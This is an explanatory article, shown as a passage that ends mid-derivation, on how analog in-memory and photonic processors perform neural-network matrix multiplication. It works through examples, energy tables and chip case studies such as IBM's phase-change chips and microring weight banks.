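# Analog, in-memory and optical computing for neural networks: how they work and whether they could matter for frontier AI before 2040

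## Why neural networks invite a different kind of computer

Analog, in-memory and optical computers for neural networks use physical effects to do most of the multiplication. A digital chip stores numbers as bits and multiplies them with logic gates. An analog chip represents a number as a voltage, a current or the brightness of a beam of light, and gets products and sums from the way those quantities combine. In-memory designs do the arithmetic inside the memory array that holds the numbers. Engineers have proposed such machines for decades, and the idea revived because neural networks need an enormous amount of one kind of arithmetic and tolerate small errors in it.

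### One layer by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and combines them with a table of numbers set during training, called weights. This operation is a matrix-vector multiplication. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs might have activations of 3, 1 and 2, with weights of 2, −1 and 3 for the first output and 0, 4 and 1 for the second.

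- First output: 2×3 + (−1)×1 + 3×2 = 11
- Second output: 0×3 + 4×1 + 1×2 = 6

Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to the running sum is one multiply-accumulate, or MAC. The layer above needs six MACs, or twelve operations, since a MAC conventionally counts as two. A simple nonlinear function then transforms the outputs (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and the results become the activations of the next layer.

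Real layers work in much the same way but are larger. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights takes 67 million MACs. A language model that uses all of its 70 billion weights takes about 70 billion MACs, or 140 billion operations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a review of optical computing, attributes the vast majority of modern inference work to this one operation, whether the network handles images or text. A machine that did only this operation, but did it very efficiently, could therefore take on much of the work of inference.

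### Training, prompts and tokens

Training sets the weights. At each step, the model runs forward on examples, a backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This takes roughly three times the arithmetic of the forward run alone. Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed.

Language model inference has two phases that load the hardware very differently. In prompt processing, or prefill, the model takes in all the tokens of the user's text at once. Each weight the chip fetches from memory serves every token, so the multipliers stay busy and their speed limits how fast this phase runs. In token generation, or decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*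 (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prompt processing as similar to training and often limited by compute, and generation as inherently sequential and limited by memory.

If each of the 70 billion weights takes one byte, every generation step has to read 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, reached 3,851 trillion 8-bit operations per second in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), so the 140 billion operations for one token would take it about 0.04 milliseconds. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts memory of the B200's type at five to eight terabytes per second. Even at eight, reading the weights would take almost 9 milliseconds, leaving the multipliers idle more than 99% of the time.

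Operators get around this by batching, which means running many users' conversations through the chip together so that reading the weights once produces a token for each. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 2N operations per byte for a batch of N conversations with 8-bit weights. On the figures above, arithmetic and weight reading would take equal time at a batch of about 240.

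Batching helps little with the other data the chip must read, the KV cache. To produce a token, the model's attention mechanism compares it with every earlier token in the conversation, using two lists of numbers per earlier token and layer, known as keys and values. The system stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each conversation has its own, so the amount to read grows in proportion to the batch size. Long and colleagues simulated a 70-billion-weight model serving 56 conversations and found that the system read 1.8 gigabytes per layer and step. The weights account for about 0.9 gigabytes of that (70 gigabytes spread over 80 layers), which leaves roughly half for the KV cache. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer make the cache even larger.

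The arithmetic speed of GPUs has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's count, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### Fewer bits per number

One remedy is to use fewer bits for each number. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its finer digits. The two common versions are FP16, which has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and BF16, which has eight and seven and so covers a wider range with less precision. With 8 bits, designers use either floating-point numbers (FP8) or integers (INT8), which give 256 evenly spaced values.

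The four-bit format E2M1 has only sixteen codes, which represent the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. No network's weights fit that scale as they stand, so a block of numbers shares a scaling factor. In MXFP4, which *Quantifying the Effect of HCLs on a Fixed-Microarchitecture MXFP4 Accelerator* (2026) describes in detail, 32 four-bit numbers share one 8-bit scale, a power of two, for an average of 4.25 bits per number. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.045 and the scale is 1/128. Dividing by the scale gives 5.76, which rounds to 6 and converts back to 0.047. A weight of 0.020 becomes 2.56, rounds to 3 and converts back to 0.023. A weight of 0.001 rounds to 0. Networks often tolerate such errors, which creates an opportunity for analog hardware.

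Numbers with fewer bits take proportionally less time to read. They also reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic, though how much depends on the circuit. The B200 does twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. *Splice-Core* (2026) cites an integer engine that needs 25.70 nanojoules for a block of 8-bit work and 7.06 for the same block at 4 bits, a factor of 3.6. But among the floating-point designs in *MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration* (2026), going from 8 bits to 4 lowers the power only from 64.5 to 38.3 milliwatts. The multiplier shrinks quickly with fewer bits, but the accumulator that holds the running sum doesn't, and it takes up 39 to 66% of the area in those designs.

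### What a GPU does and what each step costs

Most large models run on GPUs, chips with a hundred or more cores, each with a matrix unit and a small shared memory. A larger cache, the L2, serves all the cores. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), outside the processor but in the same package, hold the weights and the KV cache.

To multiply two matrices, the GPU divides the result into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. The core copies strips of weights and activations through the L2 cache into its shared memory, feeds small pieces of them to the matrix unit, adds up the partial sums and writes the finished tile out once. This procedure is designed to use each number fetched from HBM in as many multiplications as possible. Google's TPU chips do the same with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers from neighbour to neighbour. According to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for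 the AI Era*, such a grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold. Digital designers recognised the problem of moving data long ago, so any new kind of computer must compete with chips that already reduce it.

Tiling works badly when a chip generates tokens for only a few users. The matrix unit handles blocks of a fixed size, and a small batch fills only a small part of each. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that an A100, Nvidia's GPU of 2020, performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as necessary when it generated text with a small Llama model. The extra operations were multiplications by zero. This padding added no time, because the chip was waiting for memory anyway, but the padding and its share of the shared-memory traffic used up to 20.5% of the dynamic energy.

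Most of the energy figures below also come from TokenJoule. The figure for current HBM comes from *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), in which Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues measured the memory of three H200 GPUs at up to 248 watts while it delivered 4.52 terabytes per second. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures are the B200's power, which *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) lists as 1 kilowatt, divided by its measured throughput. They are upper bounds because this calculation counts all the power the chip uses as arithmetic. One picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

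| Step | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit operation | at most 0.13 pJ | B200, whole chip (*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, *From LLM to Silicon*) |
| One 8-bit operation | at most 0.26 pJ | B200, whole chip (same) |
| One 16-bit operation | 0.70 pJ | A100 matrix unit (Karfakis and colleagues) |
| One byte from a core's shared memory | 12.7 pJ | A100 (same) |
| One byte from the L2 cache | 37.7 pJ | A100 (same) |
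| One byte from HBM, including the trip across the processor | 104.9 pJ | A100 (same) |
| One byte from HBM, memory alone | about 55 pJ | H200 (Olgun and colleagues) |
| One byte over the link to another GPU | 64 pJ | A100 system (Karfakis and colleagues) |

On the A100, fetching a 16-bit weight from HBM takes about 210 pJ, roughly 150 times the 1.4 pJ needed to use it in one MAC. Lower precision reduces both figures but leaves their ratio roughly the same. At 8 bits, fetching a weight from the H200's memory takes about 55 pJ, while multiplying it on a B200 takes half a picojoule. Newer memory probably won't help much. In Olgun and colleagues' model, HBM4, the 2026 generation, uses between 0 and 6% less energy per bit at full speed than the HBM3E before it.

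The two HBM rows differ partly because they measure different things. Of the 13.1 pJ that the A100 uses per bit, Karfakis and colleagues assign 4.6 pJ to the memory and its link and 8.5 pJ to overhead on the processor. More than half of the energy counted as memory access is therefore used after the data reach the chip.

Other sources give much larger ratios. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in an interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that a multiplication takes less than a picojoule, while moving a parameter from the far side of the same chip can take a thousand. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives external memory about a hundred times the energy per byte of on-chip memory, whereas the A100 figures give three to eight times. Proposals for new hardware also tend to assume high figures. *PICNIC* (2025), a design that combines in-memory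 computing with optical links, assumes up to 30 pJ per bit for external memory, and *From LLM to Silicon* assumes about 20, against 7 to 13 in the table. (For electrical links between chips, *PICNIC* assumes less than the table does, 3 pJ per bit against 8.) The smaller numbers still support the argument for new hardware, but a good part of the advertised advantage may disappear.

### Operations per joule

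Chip makers usually quote efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so the seconds cancel:

energy per operation in pJ = 1 ÷ (TOPS/W)

The B200's 8-bit ceiling of 0.26 pJ per operation is equivalent to 3.9 TOPS/W. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as two operations, so it uses twice as much energy, a difference that is easy to forget.

Comparing figures at different precisions can mislead by much more. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) discusses an analog memory array with a published efficiency of 8,161 TOPS/W, but that figure counts 1-bit operations. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers involves 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products, so the 8-bit equivalent is 127.5 TOPS/W. The paper compares this with a digital 8-bit MAC circuit at 0.390 pJ, or 5.13 TOPS/W, and finds a 25-fold advantage for analog. Both figures are for 28-nanometre technology, which is several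 generations old, and the digital one dates from 2018. Both are also core efficiencies, which count only the multiplying circuit. The electricity bill depends on system efficiency, which counts the whole working chip or card, including its memory, signal converters and control.

### The two promises

The case for in-memory computing is that fetching a weight from memory can take a hundred times as much energy as using it. An analog in-memory chip avoids the fetch by storing each weight as a physical property of a memory cell. It sends the activations in as electrical signals and reads the finished sums off the wires. In *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) write that this reduces data movement in layers heavy with matrix multiplication. They add that the converters between digital and analog signals, calibration and device imperfections can cancel the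 gain, and that attention and the KV cache do not map naturally onto such arrays.

Optical computing could reduce the energy used to multiply numbers and to move them along wires. Electrical wires lose energy as heat, and they lose more at higher speeds. Light passes through a waveguide, the optical counterpart of a wire, with little loss, and beams of many colours can share one waveguide. According to Zhu and colleagues, a passive circuit multiplies the numbers as light travels through it, so the energy goes into putting numbers onto the light and reading them off again. An n × n matrix has n² weights but only n inputs and n outputs, so the energy for an optical multiplication should grow with n, while a digital chip uses energy for all n² MACs.

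How much this helps depends on n. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix allows 4,096 MACs for each signal that crosses between electronics and light, enough to justify the crossing even if it uses a lot of energy. Zhu and colleagues simulated 8 by 8 cores, which perform only four MACs per crossing with a single colour in a single pass. The same calculation applies to in-memory arrays, which need conversions between digital and analog signals at their edges. Dean finds analog hardware in general interesting because it could use little power, but he expects the conversions to cancel much of the saving.

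Nick Harris, chief executive of the photonics company Lightmatter, argues in *A New Kind of Computer* that optical computing needs exponentially more energy as precision increases, so the industry's move from 32-bit towards 4-bit numbers favours it. Lower precision also benefits digital logic, as the B200 shows. Harris concedes that even if the computing units used almost no energy, moving data would still limit overall efficiency.

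An in-memory array targets the rows of the table that use the most energy, at least for weights that can stay in place. An optical multiplier that draws its weights from HBM targets the rows that use the least, so in token generation with small batches it would save very little of the total energy. To save more, it needs large batches or weights that stay in the optical circuit. Ma and Patterson go further and advise researchers working on data-centre inference to improve memory and networks rather than compute.

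## How analog in-memory arrays multiply

An analog in-memory chip arranges its memory cells in a crossbar array, a grid of wires with a cell at each crossing. Inputs enter along the rows, and results leave along the columns. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* explains that the array multiplies and adds using two laws of circuit theory. Each cell performs a multiplication because the current through it equals the voltage across it times its conductance, the inverse of its resistance (Ohm's law). The column then sums these products, since currents that flow into the same wire add up (Kirchhoff's law).

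### One multiplication with real units

The layer in the previous section had activations of 3, 1 and 2, with weights of 2, −1 and 3 for the first output and 0, 4 and 1 for the second. Suppose one unit of activation is 0.1 volts and one unit of weight is a conductance of 5 microsiemens (µS). One volt across one microsiemens drives one microamp (µA). Conductance can't be negative, so each output gets two columns, one for positive weights and one for negative, and the chip subtracts the negative column's current from the positive column's.

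| Activation | Voltage | Output 1, positive column | Output 1, negative column | Output 2, positive column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 V | 10 µS, 3.0 µA | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 V | 0 | 5 µS, 0.5 µA | 20 µS, 2.0 µA |
| 2 | 0.2 V | 15 µS, 3.0 µA | 0 | 5 µS, 1.0 µA |
| Sum on the wire | | 6.0 µA | 0.5 µA | 3.0 µA |

The second output has no negative weights, so its negative column carries no current. At the foot of each column, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the current into a number. One unit of activation times one unit of weight gives 0.5 µA, so an ADC with steps of that size reads 12 and 1 for the first output and 6 and 0 for the second. Subtracting the second reading from the first in each pair gives 11 and 6, which match the results worked out by hand.

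The array does all the multiplications at once, and a larger array takes hardly any longer. But errors in the cells' conductance make the result less accurate. If the cell for the weight of 3 were 10% too conductive, the first output would be 11.6, and the ADC would round it to 12.

In many memory cells, current is only roughly proportional to voltage, so some chips keep the voltage fixed and represent each activation by how long they apply it. At 0.2 volts and one nanosecond per unit of activation, each unit of product delivers one femtocoulomb of charge. The first output then collects 12 femtocoulombs on one column and 1 on the other.

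### Splitting numbers and matrices

A single cell rarely stores a weight at 8-bit precision, so designers use bit slicing, which spreads the digits of a weight over several cells. For example, the 8-bit weight 183 equals 11 × 16 + 7, so two cells with 16 levels each can store the 11 and the 7. For an activation of 3, their columns return 33 and 21, and digital logic combines these into the product, 33 × 16 + 21 = 549. The hardware modelled in *IMC-CLINIC* splits both weights and activations into 4-bit halves, so each multiplication produces four partial products.

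An error in the upper slice counts sixteen times as much as one in the lower slice. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes designs that go further and store one bit per device. To protect the most significant bits, these designs switch on only a few rows at a time, sometimes only four, which makes them accurate but slow.

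Large matrices also have to be cut up. An array with h rows and w columns holds only part of a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, so the layer needs

number of tiles = ⌈d_in / h⌉ × ⌈d_out / w⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix fills 32 × 32 = 1,024 arrays of 256 by 256. Each output then depends on 32 arrays. Their ADCs digitise 32 partial sums, which digital logic adds together.

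Each ADC reading thus covers 256 MACs, or only 64 if the design also splits weights and activations into halves. Taller arrays would need fewer readings, but the possible range of each sum grows with the number of rows, so the ADC's steps become proportionally coarser.

### What the cells are made of

A flash cell is a transistor with an isolated layer that traps electrons, and the trapped charge determines how well the transistor conducts. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and badly as a disordered, glassy solid. A strong current pulse melts part of the material and leaves that part glassy, while a weaker pulse lets it crystallise. States in between give intermediate conductances. Resistive RAM (RRAM) has a thin oxide layer in which a strong electric field forms a conductive filament, and reversing the process breaks the filament. RRAM and phase-change cells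 are often called memristors. SRAM, the memory in processor caches, holds one bit in a small loop of transistors.

The write times, endurance and drift for the last three types come from *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (Khan, de Lima and colleagues, 2023). The flash values are typical of NOR flash, the kind that analog chips use. The last column is the number of weights on an actual chip divided by the chip's total area, based on Le Gallo and colleagues' comparison of published chips.

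| Memory | Levels per cell | Write time | Writes before wear-out | Stability | Weights per mm² of chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Many | Microseconds, with a slower erase | About 10⁵ | Keeps its state for years without power | 421,000 (40 nm) |
| Phase-change | Many, with noise | About 50 ns | 10⁵ to 10⁸ | Conductance drifts | 29,000 (14 nm) |
| RRAM | 8 to 16 or more | Over 10 ns | 10⁵ to 10⁸ | Weak drift, large differences between cells | 87,000 (22 nm, 8-bit weights) |
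| SRAM with capacitors | 2 | 1 to 10 ns | Over 10¹⁶ | No drift, but loses its data without power | 48,000 (16 nm, 4-bit weights) |

Estimates of endurance vary. Khan and colleagues say in their text that RRAM can endure more than 10¹⁰ writes, well above the range in their table. They consider phase-change memory and RRAM poorly suited to training, which constantly rewrites the weights, but promising for inference, which mostly reads them.

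Resistive cells can be much smaller than SRAM cells, but the IBM phase-change chip in the table holds fewer weights per square millimetre than an SRAM chip of a similar manufacturing generation. It uses four phase-change devices and eight transistors for each weight, and its converters and digital circuits also take up space. The RRAM chip is denser, but it stores one bit per device and performs only 0.034 trillion operations per second, compared with at least 16 trillion for IBM's chip.

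### Summing charge on capacitors

The SRAM design adds charge, while the others add current. Each cell multiplies its stored bit by one bit of the activation. If both bits are 1, it charges a capacitor to the supply voltage; otherwise, it leaves the capacitor uncharged. The circuit then connects all the capacitors in a column, so their charge evens out. If 100 of 256 capacitors are charged to 0.8 volts, the shared voltage settles at 0.8 × 100/256 ≈ 0.31 volts, which an ADC converts into the count of 100.

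This method is less noisy because a capacitor's value depends mainly on the size and spacing of metal wires, which factories control well. The transistors act only as switches, so differences between them matter little, and there is no programmed conductance to drift. According to IMC-CLINIC, the best analog designs have overcome noise from devices, heat and electronics, leaving rounding in the ADC as the unavoidable error. Its three authors are affiliated with EnCharge AI, which builds capacitor-based chips, so they have an interest in this view, but the physics supports it for the cells themselves.

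These designs take up a lot of space because each cell stores only one bit, so an 8-bit weight needs eight cells with their capacitors. Le Gallo and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 megabytes of weights per chip. Larger networks have to load weights from external memory, which brings back some of the data movement that the array was supposed to remove.

### IBM's 64-core chip

IBM's HERMES chip, designed by Le Gallo and colleagues and presented in 2023, shows how these parts fit together. It measures 12 by 12 millimetres and has 64 cores, each with a 256 by 256 array of phase-change cells. Each cell stores one weight in four devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones, and the whole chip holds 4.2 million weights.

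To write a weight, the chip sends a pulse, reads the conductance back and adjusts the next pulse, for up to 30 rounds. Each round takes nearly a microsecond, longer than a multiplication by the whole array. The weights therefore stay in place, and only activations travel between cores.

To multiply, the chip turns each activation into a voltage pulse whose length varies in steps of one nanosecond. Every core has 256 ADCs, one for each output. Each ADC contains an oscillator that runs faster when the current is higher, and a counter that tallies its cycles. A digital unit beside the array then corrects the readings, adds partial sums from other cores and applies the nonlinear function. Eight more digital units handle the extra steps of LSTMs, an older type of network for text and other sequences.

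The chip can handle positive and negative weights and activations in two ways. The fast mode processes all four sign combinations at once, in 133 nanoseconds. The accurate mode processes them one after another, which takes 520 nanoseconds. It is more accurate because phase-change devices conduct slightly differently in each direction, and this mode always reads them in the same direction.

Le Gallo and colleagues ran three networks, which they had first trained with simulated noise in the weights:

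- An image classifier with 1.9 million weights scored 92.81% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The same network in software scored 93.67%.
- An LSTM that predicts the next character of a text came within 0.1 bits per character of the software's 1.336.
- An LSTM that writes captions for photographs used all 64 cores and matched the software's scores to within normal variation.

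The analog weights were about as precise as three- to four-bit digital weights. That was enough for these tasks, though all three networks are tiny by current standards. Outside the chip, a circuit board carried the activations from one layer to the next, and software extracted the features of each photograph before captioning began.

IBM's chip reaches its headline figures of 63.1 trillion operations per second and 9.76 TOPS/W only in its fast mode. Every accuracy result comes from the accurate mode, which reaches 16.1 trillion operations per second and 2.48 TOPS/W, or 0.40 pJ per operation. Nvidia's B200 uses at most 0.26 pJ per 8-bit operation, but it benefits from much newer manufacturing and achieves that figure only when many inputs share each weight it fetches. IBM's chip doesn't need this sharing because it multiplies inputs by weights where the weights are stored.

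Even the 2.48 TOPS/W figure counts only the energy used by the arrays, pulse generators and ADCs. One layer of the image classifier, with 2,016 by 224 weights on eight cores, used 1.51 microjoules including digital processing and communication. That is 0.6 TOPS/W, a sixteenth of the headline figure. Analog multiplication used only about a third of the energy, and the split was almost the same for the captioning network's LSTM. IBM Research accurately describes the chip as a demonstration of building blocks for a future accelerator.

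### What followed

A second IBM chip from 2023, described in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, has 34 large phase-change arrays and gives up digital cores and SRAM for greater capacity. The largest network tested was a speech recognition model with 45 million weights, which used more than 140 million phase-change devices across five chips. The best of the five chips reached 12.4 TOPS/W, according to the review *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*.

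In 2025 IBM moved on to a small language model. Its researchers fitted 7.1 million distinct weights, which the model reuses in all 12 layers, onto a single chip with 28.3 million devices (*Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model*).

Other groups have worked on making more cells and improving their design. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* (2025) reports a yield of 99.99999%, or about 13 bad cells in 134 million. The system used 4,180 times less energy than a GPU to detect objects in images, but GPUs run small jobs inefficiently, so this ratio is weak evidence of the savings on large models. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes a cell with less phase-change material, which reduces the energy needed for writing, and a conductive layer alongside the material, which gives the reading current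 a steadier path.

RRAM designs have also grown. The best-known research chip, described in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022), had 48 cores and 1.6 million weights. In October 2026 the company TetraMem sent a 12-nanometre chip, the MLX300, to the factory. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) gives its capacity as up to 64 million 4-bit weights and its design target for efficiency as 50 to 80 TOPS/W. That capacity is still below the 80 million weights of the 2022 flash chip in the table above.

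These newer products are meant for small devices and laboratories. TetraMem's chip is for audio, vision and small language models. The memory maker SK hynix built an experimental RRAM processor for edge devices with TetraMem and the University of Southern California. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, found the processor's energy efficiency promising but wrote that its full potential had not been demonstrated. Weebit Nano, another RRAM company, showed an in-memory computing board for AI researchers in November (Turudic, 2026, *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026*).

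### High precision from 3-bit cells

A crossbar normally takes a matrix A and a vector x and returns the product Ax. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues at Peking University (2025) used RRAM to build a machine that instead takes A and b and finds the x for which Ax = b. This is matrix inversion, which matters in scientific computing and wireless communication. Some methods for training neural networks also use it, but ordinary inference doesn't.

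The solver connects an array to amplifiers in a feedback loop, and the voltages settle at an approximate answer. In one test the answer was good to only about 2.4 bits. The machine improves it in a cycle:

1. A second set of arrays multiplies the matrix by the latest correction to the answer. Bit slicing over cells with eight levels each makes this product precise.
2. The machine subtracts the product to find how much of b remains unexplained.
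3. The feedback circuit solves for that remainder, which gives the next correction.

Each round adds about three bits. After ten rounds, Zuo and colleagues had inverted a 16 by 16 matrix to 24-bit precision, comparable to the 32-bit floating-point numbers of ordinary computers. So noisy cells can give very precise results, but this takes many array multiplications. Three rounds on a 4 by 4 example with 12-bit numbers took 288.

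The precision and response times are measured results. The feedback circuit took 120 nanoseconds on a 4 by 4 matrix, and a multiplication took 60 nanoseconds. The widely quoted advantages of 1,000 times in throughput and 100 times in energy efficiency are projections. For 128 by 128 matrices, the measured response times would give about 10 times the throughput and three to five times the energy efficiency of digital processors. That estimate assumes 32 by 32 feedback arrays, but the largest so far is 8 by 8. The 1,000-fold figure assumes faster amplifiers and a single 128 by 128 array.

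The speedup depends just as much on the baseline. Zuo and colleagues compare throughput with a single core of an Nvidia H100, which has more than 14,000 cores. A news report carried by Peking University (2025) omits this detail and presents the 1,000-fold speedup as a gain over the whole GPU. A chip could also hold many solvers, but nobody has built such a chip yet, and the ADCs would take up most of its area.

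### Keeping the arithmetic digital

Digital in-memory computing keeps the weights close to the arithmetic but adds the products digitally. In an SRAM version, a logic gate at each cell multiplies the stored bit by one bit of the activation. A tree of adders sums the results for the column, and further logic shifts and combines the sums for the remaining bits. The example layer would output exactly 11 and 6 every time. The design needs no ADCs and doesn't drift. But adding 256 one-bit products takes 255 adders, while an analog array needs only a wire and a converter.

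Memory makers apply the same idea to DRAM, the dense memory that holds the weights of large models. DRAM chips consist of blocks called banks. Khan and colleagues describe an SK hynix design with 16 multipliers and an adder tree beside each bank, and a Samsung design that puts 16-bit floating-point units beside the banks of HBM. They class both as computing near memory because the data still leave the cells, though they need not leave the memory chip. Samsung's version works with existing processors and memory controllers. Software is a harder problem. Khan and colleagues quote Meta engineers who investigated processing in memory for their own workloads and called programmability perhaps the biggest challenge.

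## How photonic processors multiply

A photonic processor multiplies signals by weights and adds the results, as a crossbar array does, but its signals are beams of light instead of currents. A laser supplies the light, and waveguides carry it across the chip. A modulator dims a beam by an amount set by a voltage. Two modulators in a row multiply two numbers. If the first passes half of the light and the second passes three quarters of what is left, 37.5% (0.5 × 0.75) gets through. A photodetector adds the results because its current is proportional to the total light that lands on it.

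### One dot product in light

The first output of the example layer combined activations of 3, 1 and 2 with weights of 2, −1 and 3. Suppose 0.1 milliwatts of light represents one unit of activation, and each unit of weight lets 25% of the light through. Brightness can't be negative, so the light for negative weights goes to a separate detector.

| Activation | Light in | Weight | Share passed | Positive detector | Negative detector |
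|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 mW | 2 | 50% | 0.150 mW | |
| 1 | 0.1 mW | −1 | 25% | | 0.025 mW |
| 2 | 0.2 mW | 3 | 75% | 0.150 mW | |
| Total | | | | 0.300 mW | 0.025 mW |

One unit of activation times one unit of weight gives 0.025 milliwatts, so the detectors receive 12 units and 1 unit, a difference of 11. The layer's second output needs the same activations, so a splitter must divide each input beam into two copies, each with half the light.

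The chip in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* contains little more than a laser, two modulators and a receiver that accumulates charge. It computes products one after another, at 120 billion operations per second. The B200's measured 8-bit rate is about 32,000 times higher. To compete, optical chips must do many multiplications at once, and there are several ways to arrange that.

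### Interferometer meshes

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits light between two waveguides, delays it in one and recombines the two beams. The waves reinforce each other where they arrive in step and cancel where they arrive out of step, so the delay determines how much light leaves through each of the two outputs. Engineers express the delay as a phase angle θ, with 360° equal to one wavelength.

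The parts that split and mix the light are couplers. Putra, Serunjogi and colleagues (2026), in *DxPTA*, give the matrix for a coupler, and multiplying out the sequence of coupler, delay and coupler gives the matrix for the whole interferometer. With a second phase shifter φ on the first input, it is

T = j·e^(jθ/2) × [ e^(jφ)·sin(θ/2), cos(θ/2) ; e^(jφ)·cos(θ/2), −sin(θ/2) ]

The semicolon separates the two rows, and j is the square root of −1. The factor in front shifts the phase of both outputs equally and doesn't affect their brightness. The matrix acts on the light wave's amplitude, which can be negative. Brightness is the square of the amplitude. If light enters only through the first input, a fraction sin²(θ/2) of it leaves through the first output. Setting θ to 90°, 60° and 120° passes 50%, 25% and 75% of the light, so three interferometers with these settings could serve as the weight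 modulators in the table.

Larger matrices need a mesh of interferometers. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix W into three factors, W = UΣV†. V† and U redistribute the light among the waveguides without losing any, while Σ scales the light in each waveguide separately. According to *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026), networks of couplers and phase shifters can perform any U and V†, and attenuators can perform Σ as long as its values lie between 0 and 1. Passive parts can't amplify light, so the chip works with a scaled-down matrix, and the electronics scale the result back up.

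For a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the common factor is 6.71 and the steps are:

1. An interferometer with θ = 90° performs V†.
2. An attenuator cuts the amplitude in the second waveguide to a third.
3. An interferometer with θ = 36.9° performs U.

If both inputs have an amplitude of 1, the first interferometer sends all the light into the first waveguide, with an amplitude of 1.41, so the attenuator has no light to dim. The last interferometer splits the light into amplitudes of 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying these by 6.71 gives 3 and 9, the correct product.

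For an N by N matrix, software sets the phases of one interferometer at a time so that each interferometer zeroes one entry below the diagonal of U. U has N(N−1)/2 such entries and needs one interferometer for each. V† needs the same number, and Σ needs N attenuators, for a total of N² components.

Yichen Shen and colleagues demonstrated a neural network of this kind in 2017. Their chip had 56 interferometers, each with a small heater that set its phase, according to the review *Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications*, so the weights were stored as temperatures. Such heaters take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle, according to Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*. The decomposition takes longer, about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a 12 by 12 matrix, according to Zhu and colleagues. They conclude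 that meshes don't suit attention, where the matrix comes from the user's text and changes with every token.

Meshes also lose light. Jahannia and colleagues give a loss of 0.2 to 0.5 decibels per interferometer, or 5 to 11%, and about 6.5 decibels for a 16 by 16 mesh, so 22% of the light gets through. The losses compound, so at the same rate a 64 by 64 mesh would let through only about 0.25%.

### Microring banks

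A microring is a tiny loop of waveguide next to a straight one. Light of one wavelength leaves the straight waveguide and builds up in the loop, while other wavelengths pass by. Warming the ring shifts this wavelength slightly, which changes how much light the ring removes at the original wavelength.

In a microring weight bank, each activation has its own colour, and all the colours travel through one waveguide. The waveguide splits into one branch for each output. On each branch, a row of rings applies the weights, one ring per colour, and a photodetector at the end adds the colours together. The example layer would need three colours, two branches and six rings. Software can set each ring from its weight without decomposing the matrix, and the rings take up less space than interferometers, but they are more sensitive to temperature.

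These banks compute with brightness, which can't be negative. If activations and weights can both be negative, each multiplication therefore becomes four, one for each combination of signs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this increases hardware complexity and energy use by a factor of two to four.

Heaters usually hold the weights. A patch of phase-change material on the waveguide can replace a heater, absorbing more or less light depending on its state. As in electronic memories, the material needs no power to keep its state but wears out with rewriting, so it suits weights that rarely change. Zhu and colleagues describe another option, in which a capacitor beside each ring holds the ring's voltage. One set of DACs can then refresh the array row by row, which reduces the number needed from N² to N.

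### Crossbars that modulate both numbers

Attention multiplies one set of freshly computed numbers by another, so a processor for it has to change both quickly. The best-known design for this is the Lightening-Transformer, whose basic unit Putra and colleagues explain. One modulator sets the amplitude of a beam to x, and another sets a beam of the same colour to y. A coupler mixes them and produces (x + y)/√2 at one output and (x − y)/√2 at the other, apart from a phase that the detectors ignore. The detectors measure brightness, which is the square of the amplitude, and subtracting one reading from the other leaves

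½(x + y)² − ½(x − y)² = 2xy

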